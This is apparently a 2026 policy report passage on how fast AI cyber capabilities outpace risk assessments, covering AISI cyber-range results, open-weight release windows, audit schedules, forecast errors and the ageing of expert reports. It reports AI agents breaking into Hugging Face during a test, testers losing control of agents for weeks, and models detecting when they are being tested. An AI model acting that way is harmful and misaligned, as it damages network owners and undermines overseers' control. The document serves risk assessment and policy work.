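| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus and other baseline protections | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside a better-protected version, with only a vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | With a foothold in a well-secured network | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

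So few attempts can't show which model is better, only that neither is far ahead on these ranges. Kimi's success on Doing Life Advanced is notable because it had to break in from outside, which the Zero Energy test had barely covered. But the range had no defenders to notice it, and the designers had planted a route. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, quotes AISI's caution that neither Doing Life range necessarily shows that a model could compromise a well-defended network.

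Each successful run cost about $42. An attacker also pays for failed runs, so if those cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Neither cost would deter a criminal group hoping for a ransom.

AISI's December tests did not cover exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the new model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. This is a sensible precaution for an open model because it doesn't rely on a filter that users can remove. But people who download the weights can try to train the ability back in, and a test of the original release can't show how hard that would be.

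### How much time defenders have

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Defenders therefore had just under five months between the release of Mythos 5, a closed model, and the date when anyone could run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately.

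The length of the window depends on which model it is counted from. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks over Mythos Preview, which dates from April. Counting from April would make the window about seven months. AISI's range of four to seven months covers the estimates from both starting points, which is one reason to plan with the whole range instead of its midpoint.

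Defenders lose part of the window before they know about it. AISI published its comparison 34 days after the promised date for the weights, so an organisation that waited for official confirmation learned of the deadline after it had passed. The more pressing case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. If the gap is four to seven months, a comparable open model would arrive between early January and early April 2027. When AISI announced on 1 December that Astra had solved Zero Energy, nearly three months had already passed, leaving one to four months.

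For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives mid-March to mid-June 2027. This assumes that the gap will hold for a jump as large as the one the Astra models made. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat such jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a model from the Mythos family, which makes the assumption more plausible. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

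Some defenders can use the window better than others. In June, according to Martin, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A hospital in Europe would then have faced the same deadline as one in Ohio, but without access to that model to find its weaknesses. The window also doesn't protect against attackers who can already get a closed model to help them, as the espionage groups described earlier did.

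### Fixed dates or triggering events

A calendar schedule is easy to budget for and check, since anyone can see that a quarterly report is late. It also forces a review even when nothing dramatic has happened. But a major model can appear the day after a test and may then go untested until the next one. An event trigger avoids that delay if somebody notices the event and has the staff to respond.

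Different events call for different work, and a full set of tests is often unnecessary.

| Event | Example | What to look at again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or checkpoint | A newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved Cooling Tower about a month after the original launch | A short fixed set of tests, then the expensive ones if scores have moved |
| Jump in training compute | A fourfold rise in effective compute, under Anthropic's 2024 policy | Dangerous capabilities, before staff use the model widely |
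| New tools or scaffold | Better software around models raised success rates by almost 40% in AISI's comparison | Older models that attackers can still use |
| Fall in price | $1.19 instead of $85 for a 100-million-token run | How many attackers could afford an attempt, and how often |
| Release of weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro in November | Every conclusion that relied on the developer's safeguards |
| Serious incident | The Hugging Face breach | The assumption that the incident contradicts, including in older assessments |

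The first row is the hardest for outsiders to watch for. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, could report on the newer checkpoint only because Anthropic had given it to AISI. Price falls and weight releases are public, so a health agency or a small research group can watch for those itself. News can also trigger a reassessment. Constantin reported that after AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

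Event triggers also miss small improvements that add up. Five successive updates that each improve a model by 15% double its ability, but none would set off a trigger that requires a 50% improvement. Compute triggers have a similar problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites data showing that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. On that growth alone, Anthropic's fourfold trigger would have fired about every 11 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the hacking horizon would have grown about fivefold in that time. The policy's second condition, which requires a reassessment after six months of other improvements, would have limited the horizon's growth to about 2.4-fold.

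Assessments are therefore best reviewed when a trigger event occurs or a maximum interval runs out, whichever comes first. The interval should be short for capabilities and can be longer for things that change slowly.

### Auditing slow and fast matters differently

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to outside audits of AI companies. They propose periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and reviews after major events such as new releases and serious incidents. They also propose continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, including how a model behaves when customers use it through the company's programming interface. They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks".

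Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly audit findings lose their value at three levels of a company. The table's last column shows one way to combine this comparison with Brundage and colleagues' proposal.

| What the auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Possible schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including its dangerous capabilities and filters | Fast | At every release, with automated tests in between |
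| Systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response | Moderately | Twice a year and after incidents |
| Governance, including who can stop a release | Slowly | Once a year and after any change of policy |

According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, major models were coming out roughly every 110 days, so an annual model audit would miss two or three releases between audits. Model audits are also the most expensive kind and interfere most with releases, so Gomez and colleagues favour auditing different levels at different frequencies.

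The view that governance changes infrequently looks optimistic after 2026, when Anthropic changed its policy in February, May and July. An auditor who had approved the January arrangements and planned to return a year later would have been vouching for rules that no longer applied.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach explicit assumptions to each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, a testing body might state that a model can't complete a certain attack with 50 million tokens and the tools listed, and that this conclusion expires on 31 March, or earlier if the developer releases a new checkpoint or publishes the weights. Readers could then see when to stop relying on it. Very few published test results carry such a condition, though adding one would take only a few lines.

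Continuous monitoring is harder to arrange because it requires confidential access that most outsiders lack, and the two highest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define aren't yet feasible. Monitoring also does little good if nobody acts on the results, as happened with OpenAI's early alert in the Hugging Face case.

### Duties to update an assessment

Law and company policy already require some reassessment, mostly through a combination of set intervals and triggering events. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. By default, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models every three months.

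Under the European Union's voluntary code, a signatory reassesses its framework at least once a year. It updates its safety report on a model at least every six months while that model is among its most capable, with some exceptions. It updates the report sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Annual reviews are reasonable for the framework's rules but would be far too slow for test results.

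The event-based duties rely on the company's own judgment of whether a modification is substantial or whether its earlier reasoning still holds. The frameworks have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. They recommend change logs, which would let outsiders see whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment. They also note that better scaffolds or new kinds of attack can require new safeguards even if the model hasn't changed, so a duty that applies only to new models will miss part of the risk.

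Internal auditors could check whether a company keeps to its own schedule, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving them. Commitment 8 of the European code calls for signatories to assign responsibility for assurance to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code does not specify who does the assurance work or how they organise it.

### Looking ahead with forecasts

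Forecasts could shorten the delay further by letting an assessor prepare for a capability before any model has it. But recent forecasts have been poor, and most underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

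| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
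| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd, who was more bullish than most, gives two reasons why the forecasts missed. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the scale of benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks. Risk assessors are especially likely to make this mistake, because a model that succeeds at 2% of dangerous tasks seems harmless.

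The scoring has limits. Todd chose the questions, and some of the forecasts Todd graded were Todd's own. The outcomes also share a cause, because one general acceleration would make many forecasts too slow at once and make anyone inclined to expect fast progress look skilled. Forecasters did not underestimate everything, since most correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The biosecurity forecasters discussed earlier similarly underestimated test scores but overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory.

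Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results, and the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% against an actual 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. This was the largest miss, which is a concern for cyber planners, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

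People are also too sure of their forecasts. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident contained the answer. On one question, about how well AI would do in programming contests, respondents could have given a range from 0 to 100, but their ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could turn out to be right.

An assessor can still use forecasts if they cover only a few months and give a wide range. Suppose the last test put a model family's horizon at four hours and the next test is three months away. A doubling time of eight months predicts 5.2 hours, and one of 2.5 months predicts 9.2. The assessor writes this range down before the test. If the result is ten hours, progress was faster than even the shorter doubling time predicted, so the assessor needs to lower the warning level and shorten the testing interval immediately. If the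 result is below 5.2 hours, progress may have slowed, but the assessor should first check that the test gave the model enough tokens and good enough tools, because a weak test would produce the same number.

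## What expert reports published at intervals can and cannot do

Most governments have no body like AISI and can't test models on their own schedule. They rely on panels of experts who read the research and publish a summary once a year or less often. The best-known summary of AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. By December, some of its statements were badly out of date, while others were still sound. A reader can often tell in advance which statements will last.

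### Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and how

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit called for the International AI Safety Report in 2023. Britain commissioned it and AISI runs the secretariat, according to a press release from the office of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Planning for the second began a month later, and that edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

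A team of more than 30 wrote the text, and the rest of the hundred or so experts advised or reviewed. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered all the comments but decided for themselves which to adopt.

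Governments have a limited role in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of its advisory panel. These members give only technical feedback, and the report neither makes recommendations nor endorses any policy. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, although many American researchers contributed.

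The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. Its newest evidence was about 65 days old at publication and is now just over a year old. In that time, the hacking time horizon would have grown sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates. The figures for coding agents seem to describe models available by August 2025, so they were already six months old when the report appeared.

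Two months is quick for a review of this size, and most of the ageing happens after publication. If a new edition comes out every February with the same two-month delay, its newest evidence will be between two and 14 months old while that edition is current, or eight months on average. Halving the delay would reduce the average only to seven months, whereas publishing twice a year would reduce it to five.

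### The February 2026 edition against the record

The table compares six statements from the second edition with the nearest evidence available by December 2026.

| Statement by Bengio and colleagues | Nearest later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete coding tasks of about half an hour 80% of the time, and this length doubles every seven months | Three hours by April 2026, at the same success rate | Overtaken |
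| Experts see a 50% chance that AI scores 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 | Overtaken |
| Most experts agree that AI can't solve mathematics and science problems that need novel insight | A new attack on the HAWK signature scheme in July, and a famous open problem in mathematics solved in September | Overturned |
| Nobody has reported AI carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Overturned, though no malicious user was involved |
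| Evidence that AI helps novices with biological weapons is mixed | No significant uplift on the main outcome of the largest laboratory trial, but large uplift on computer-based tasks | Held |
| Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards | 3.2% of 1,196 models have documented safeguards | Held, on a different sample |

The two coding figures are comparable because both come from METR and use an 80% success rate. Bengio and colleagues also gave a figure of just over two hours at 50% success. Anyone who compared their half-hour figure, which is for 80% success, with a later 50% figure would find roughly fourfold growth even if the models hadn't improved.

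Going from half an hour to three hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents would have reached three hours in February 2027, counting from August 2025. They reached it about ten months earlier.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had hinted at the faster pace in October 2025. It reported that the length of task the best systems completed half the time had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. That is a tripling in seven months, or a doubling at least every 4.4 months. The estimate of a seven-month doubling time came from six years of data, so it was reasonable to prefer it to a trend based on two points. But AISI made a similar choice with its hacking estimate, and both estimates turned out to be too slow.

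The mathematics comparison is less exact because the experts' forecast covered undergraduate-level problems, while the 94% score may also cover harder ones. If so, the result is more striking, because models probably do at least as well on the easier problems. The experts expected models to take about four years to reach 75%, but models passed that score within one year.

The claim about novel insight comes from a list of five things that most experts agreed AI couldn't do. Another was carrying out projects of several days without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about two and a half working days. This is only one kind of project in one field, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that AI can't do something. Results in hacking and mathematics don't settle the other three items, which concerned household robots,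 text free of false statements, and languages with little material online.

The cyber statement was true when written, because it covered only reported attacks and nobody had reported one of this kind. But by the time the report came out, the first of the break-ins by Anthropic's models had already happened, unnoticed. By 23 September, Bengio was telling the UN Security Council that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

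The match is imperfect here too, because the statement appeared in a chapter on malicious use and no criminal was behind the Hugging Face attack. In the criminal and state operations that Anthropic described in September, people still chose targets or took over at some points. If the statement meant that no criminal had handed over a whole attack to AI, the public evidence doesn't clearly contradict it. But a break-in by a careless developer's agent is no less dangerous to a hospital than one by a criminal's agent.

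One reason Bengio and colleagues gave for their cyber assessment went out of date even faster. They wrote that models couldn't reliably carry out long attacks because they lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. They had good evidence for this in 2025, but the Zero Energy results show that the best models have largely overcome this weakness, at least on an undefended network.

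The biological assessment lasted better, although it does not include an important study, Active Site's laboratory trial, which was published the same month as the report, after the cut-off. Including the trial would have given the description "mixed" more support. The report also said that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. That is still true, but newer models have done better on similar tests.

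A statement about loss of control is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, and defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control. In the summer of 2026, testers lost control of agents, in OpenAI's case for weeks, but they were able to stop them. The statement therefore still holds under that definition, but a reader who remembers only that AI can't pose this risk would be badly misinformed.

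### Which statements last

The statements that failed were figures for the best models, forecasts that extended an old trend, and claims that AI couldn't do something or that nobody had reported it doing so. All of them depend on the most capable model, which changes several times a year. A claim that AI can do something is much more likely to stay true, because developers rarely lose a capability once they have it. Safeguards may stop the public from using it, but the same methods will probably produce it again.

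The reports' explanations have also stayed accurate. The skills used to repair software still help people attack it, developers still can't recall open-weight models, and pre-release tests still predict real-world effects poorly. Facts about institutions and habits that change slowly stay accurate too. For example, the share of biological tools with safeguards barely changed between two surveys, even though the second covered three times as many models and counted only documented safeguards.

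Statements about uncertainty stay accurate longest, but this is partly because they rule out so little. Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and illustrated this with four scenarios from the OECD. No result from 2026 could contradict that range. The range was a fair summary of what experts believed, but a planner who gave every scenario equal weight would have prepared far too little for the fast one.

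### Updates between editions

After the first edition of their annual report, Bengio and colleagues published two short Key Updates, the first on 15 October 2025 and the second in November. They explained that a single annual report couldn't capture the pace of change. They also worried that people get used to new capabilities so quickly that they lose their sense of how fast AI is improving. In January 2025, reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people used them daily.

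The first update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25%. Leading models could write a working exploit at the first attempt for almost 30% of a set of real software flaws, up from less than 10%. The update also warned that some models could detect when they were being tested.

The second update covered risk management and technical safeguards. The number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked. In the press release, the chair of the International AI Safety Report said the aim was to keep giving decision-makers timely updates.

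Even the updates went out of date quickly. The first update put the best FrontierMath score at about 25%, and eleven weeks later, at the end of 2025, Epoch AI put it at 40.7%. But the update was still much closer to the truth than the January edition.

The team published both Key Updates and the second edition in less than four months, leading up to the summit in India. No further Key Update seems to have followed. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, still listed only two when officials revised the page on 1 June 2026. The first update appeared about nine months after the edition it updated. On the same schedule, an update to the second edition would have appeared in early November 2026, in time to correct the four failed statements in the table.

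Reports published at a fixed interval would have left readers uninformed during the summer, when they most needed an update. The Hugging Face breach and the first completion of a cyber range would each have justified a two-page correction. Updating readers after such events requires a small permanent team with authority to publish without waiting for a summit.

### The UN panel

The United Nations now has its own series. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

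The UN scientific panel describes much the same evidence dilemma as the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel also observed that governments are basing major decisions on conflicting sources that don't necessarily reflect local conditions. This matters most to countries where few people build or test AI.

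Hugging Face disclosed its breach about two weeks after the panel published. The next annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which leaves a gap of about ten months. The panel plans to publish thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues in the meantime. Whether these briefs help will depend on how quickly the panel can agree on them. A brief on AI agents in August 2026 would have been far more useful than one in March 2027.

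Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader mandate. But Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and both groups read much of the same research, so a conclusion that appears in both reports is not two independent findings.

### Slower cycles

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a report only every five years. A 12-person panel led by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote the third report, published on 10 November 2026. The panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

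The study is unsuited to deciding which model to test next, but it is still useful because each panel answers the same 12 questions and compares developments with the previous panel's assessments (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). This can reveal changes that annual reports tend to miss. For example, the 2026 panel concluded that military AI had gone from speculation to a major force in active conflicts in five years, and that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are trustworthy.

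The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also takes several years over each assessment. Its sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. The part on physical science, published in August 2021, covered papers accepted by the end of that January, so its newest evidence was about six months old. That is three times the delay of the *International AI Safety Report*, but it matters much less. The planet is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so a five-year-old figure is wrong by little more than a tenth of a degree.

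Governments also have much more say in the climate reports than in the AI report. Their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room. This is slow and encourages cautious wording, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dismiss later. The experts who write the AI report have full discretion, so they can write more freely and publish faster, but governments can ignore it.

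Copying the climate panel's cycle would therefore be a mistake. A better model is the yearly update of a few key indicators that climate scientists publish between assessments, using methods that follow the panel's own. An AI panel could publish a similar update every quarter with perhaps ten numbers, such as the time horizon at 80% success and the open-weight gap.

### What these reports do well

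The strongest argument for periodic reports is that they give governments a common account of the facts. China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom all nominated members to the same advisory panel. Their diplomats can disagree about what to do without first arguing about whether AI models can find software flaws. Even an accurate bulletin from one company or one country's testing body can't do this, because other governments will suspect the publisher's motives. Leaving out recommendations also helps, because a government can then accept the evidence without committing to a policy.

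The writers are also independent of the developers, who can comment on drafts but can't remove findings. An official who reads only system cards and launch announcements sees the tests and baselines each company chose. Bengio and colleagues instead compare evidence from many companies and universities, and point out where tests are contaminated or unrepresentative.

Countries without their own testing bodies benefit most from these reports. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Chile nominated members, so their experts could question the draft before publication. A ministry in one of these countries would need a large staff to review the same research itself. The UN panel extends this access, with members from all five UN regions and an executive summary in six languages.

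Slow review also protects readers from hype. The second edition describes a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. It also explains that code written by agents can pass automatic tests and still need a lot of work before it is usable. The AI100 panel found that AI's economic impact doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or company returns. These findings may change, but fast-moving news coverage leaves out findings like them.

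Finally, dated statements in a public document let readers measure progress. Many people in 2026 felt that AI had advanced faster than experts expected. The second edition shows how much faster, because it gives figures that others can check.

### Where they fall short

The obvious weakness of periodic reports is delay. When capabilities are rising, an old report nearly always underestimates them. Several old reports will therefore tend to err in the same direction, and readers may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

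A panel that relies on published evidence also lacks access to much of the evidence that matters. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally, and an unreleased model was largely responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments withhold evidence too, including the White House's testing framework and CAISI's recent reports.

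Relying on outside evidence limits the panel's independence. The writers can interpret the evidence on cyber misuse as they like, but most of it comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, and much of that comes from AI and security companies. If a developer doesn't look for misuse or doesn't disclose it, the panel has no evidence from that developer to interpret.

Consensus makes the wording cautious. "Experts disagree" is often accurate, but readers can't tell from it which experts have been right before. The second edition, which Bengio chaired, describes risks in measured terms and doesn't necessarily represent his views. In his September speech, he told the Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat". New incidents explain some of the contrast. One person can also speak more plainly than a hundred, though whether that is an advantage depends on the person's judgement.

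Finally, no one has to act on a panel's report. In 2026, the American government asked OpenAI to limit its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow capability assessments. It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, according to *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). These decisions concerned particular models within weeks of their completion, too soon for a yearly report to have informed them. Panels have more influence on slower decisions, such as whether to set up a testing body or require companies to report incidents.

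Other annual series share these limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is part of a new annual series for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. It assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using data up to 31 August 2026 for publication in November. Fewer than 30% of the countries have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This kind of finding suits an annual report because few countries would build a reporting system between the cut-off and publication. The report has no similar cut-off date for its analysis of risks, where readers would need it more.

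### Faster formats

Bengio and colleagues note that nobody maintains a single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities, and they call existing reviews, including their own, "static snapshots". Medicine offers a model in the living systematic review, in which reviewers search for new studies at short intervals, often monthly, and revise their conclusions when new evidence warrants it. The World Health Organization used this approach for its guidance on COVID-19 treatments, so doctors didn't have to wait for the next edition.

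Living reviews would be harder to apply to AI. Medical reviewers can often combine trials that measure the same outcome, while AI testers use different token budgets, tools and success rates. Models also replace one another, so a new result is often about a different model and can't simply be averaged with older ones. Nominees from 29 countries couldn't review a new version every month. RAND's planned observatory for biological AI tools comes close to a living review, but it covers a single field and relies on a much smaller group of experts.

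Short bulletins are the fastest way to explain an event. The UK and US testing bodies published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the July break-ins in one issue, and the next, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), added new details about OpenAI's agents on 18 August. Bulletin writers publish corrections quickly, but they choose what to cover, and a reader who misses an issue may never see the correction.

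Dashboards are best for numbers that change often. SecureBio and Epoch AI publish scores for new models, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) appears alongside news of dashboards that track how AI affects jobs. Dashboards are easy to misread without an explanation. Someone who saw only SecureBio's chart, for example, might mistake a rise in refusals for a fall in danger.

| Format | Likely age of the newest evidence | Who checks it | Best use |
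|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 2 to 14 months | Many experts, with government nominees | Shared facts, explanations, slow trends |
| Continuously updated review | 1 to 2 months | A standing team | Questions on which comparable studies keep arriving |
| Short bulletin | Days to weeks | A few authors | New models and incidents |
| Dashboard | Days to weeks after a test | The organisation that runs it | Scores, prices and dates |

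The ages for the last three are rough estimates. The annual report is the hardest format to replace because it is the only one that involves governments' experts. It would probably be best to keep the report for explanations and move the numbers that go out of date quickly to a dashboard overseen by the same panel. When a number passes a level set in advance, the panel would publish a short bulletin explaining what has changed.

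Expert panels could also score their own earlier statements. *The State of AI Report*, an investor's annual review, makes predictions each year and later scores them (Benaich, 2026). The second *International AI Safety Report* lists developments since the first but doesn't mark the first report's statements as right or wrong. A page that did this would show readers how quickly each chapter goes out of date and in which direction its authors tend to err.

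### Using a report that is already old

Suppose a health ministry official is writing a security plan for hospitals in December 2026 and has the February edition. The official should first note the cut-off, November 2025, and then look for the date of the evidence behind any figure the plan will use.

The official would next check the statements most likely to have become false. Searching the cyber chapter for "cannot", "not yet" and "have not been reported" takes a few minutes, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove each claim. The official would soon find the break-ins of July 2026 and AISI's results on Zero Energy. The plan can no longer assume that an automated intruder will get stuck after a few steps, so it should allow hours for a response instead of days.

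To update a number, the official needs a newer value of the same measure, with the same success rate and a similar token budget. If there isn't one, it is better to keep the old figure with its date than to use one that isn't comparable. "About half an hour at 80% success, as of 2025" is true, and readers can see that it may be out of date, but the figure is misleading without the date and the success rate.

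Much of the chapter can stay as it is. Its explanation of why defenders are slow to adopt AI tools still applies, because hospitals, unlike criminals, need proof that a tool is reliable. The lists of evidence gaps are also worth reading because they show where new studies would matter most. In the biology chapter, Bengio and colleagues called for larger controlled studies of how much models help people develop weapons. An official who looked for such studies would find the Active Site trial, then the November reanalysis, and would learn that the reassuring result came from models that gave worse advice than today's.

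## Acting on a warning before the evidence is complete

Suppose testers find signs that a finished model could break into hospital networks, but they need another month to be sure. The developer has other options besides releasing the model on schedule or cancelling it, and a government that hears the same warning also has several. The table lists the main ones, roughly from least to most burdensome.

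| Response | Evidence it needs | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | A credible sign that attackers may soon be able to do something new | Mostly. Extra patching does little harm, but people remember false alarms, and a detailed warning can help attackers |
| Strengthen safeguards | A plausible kind of misuse that a filter could block | Fully. The developer can loosen a filter within days |
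| Limit access to trusted users | Tests showing that the model is well ahead of what attackers can already get | Fully, since the developer can admit more users later |
| Delay release | A specific question that more testing could settle | Mostly. The release can go ahead later, but a rival may get there first |
| Restrict training | Evidence that the model is dangerous even inside the company, or that safeguards can't keep up | Partly. Training can restart, but the company may have lost its lead |

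The table assumes a closed model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so it makes sense to delay an open release on weaker evidence than would justify delaying a closed one.

A response to a warning is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is true, multiplied by the damage the response would prevent, exceeds the response's cost. Suppose a true warning means $1 billion in damage, and each of three responses would prevent half of it. Alerting defenders for $1 million is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.2% chance of being true. The threshold rises to 5% for a filter that costs $25 million in lost business, and to 20% for a release delay that costs $100 million. Nobody has such exact figures, but the calculation shows why the strength of evidence required depends on the response.

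### Britain's warning to defenders

The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, chose the cheapest response on 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, the agency said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. It gave technical teams three priorities:

- Remove internet access from everything that doesn't need it. Patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously for signs of an intruder.
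- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume an attacker may already be inside.
- Strengthen everything else, with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups, practice at responding to incidents, and no unsupported software.

The evidence was incomplete because AISI hadn't shown that the models could avoid detection in a live network. But the NCSC acknowledged that none of its advice was new, and following it will make an organisation safer even if the AI threat turns out to be smaller than feared. The main drawback is that patching within hours leaves little time to check whether an update breaks something, which matters a lot in a hospital. Fast patching also doesn't help with flaws that attackers find before the software's maker does.

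It is hard to tell whether such warnings work. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

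The patching may have prevented attacks, attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, or investigators may have missed some intrusions. The number of patches also overstates the improvement in security, because a patch protects only those who install it and shows attackers where the flaw was. NCSC official Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defences would struggle to keep up.

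### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with a warning and gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders of critical software a head start, and lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the participants. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026).

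The evidence for restricting access to Claude Mythos was unusually strong. By the time Anthropic did so, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major browser and operating system (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). These flaws were in software people were using, so nobody had to infer the danger from a test score.

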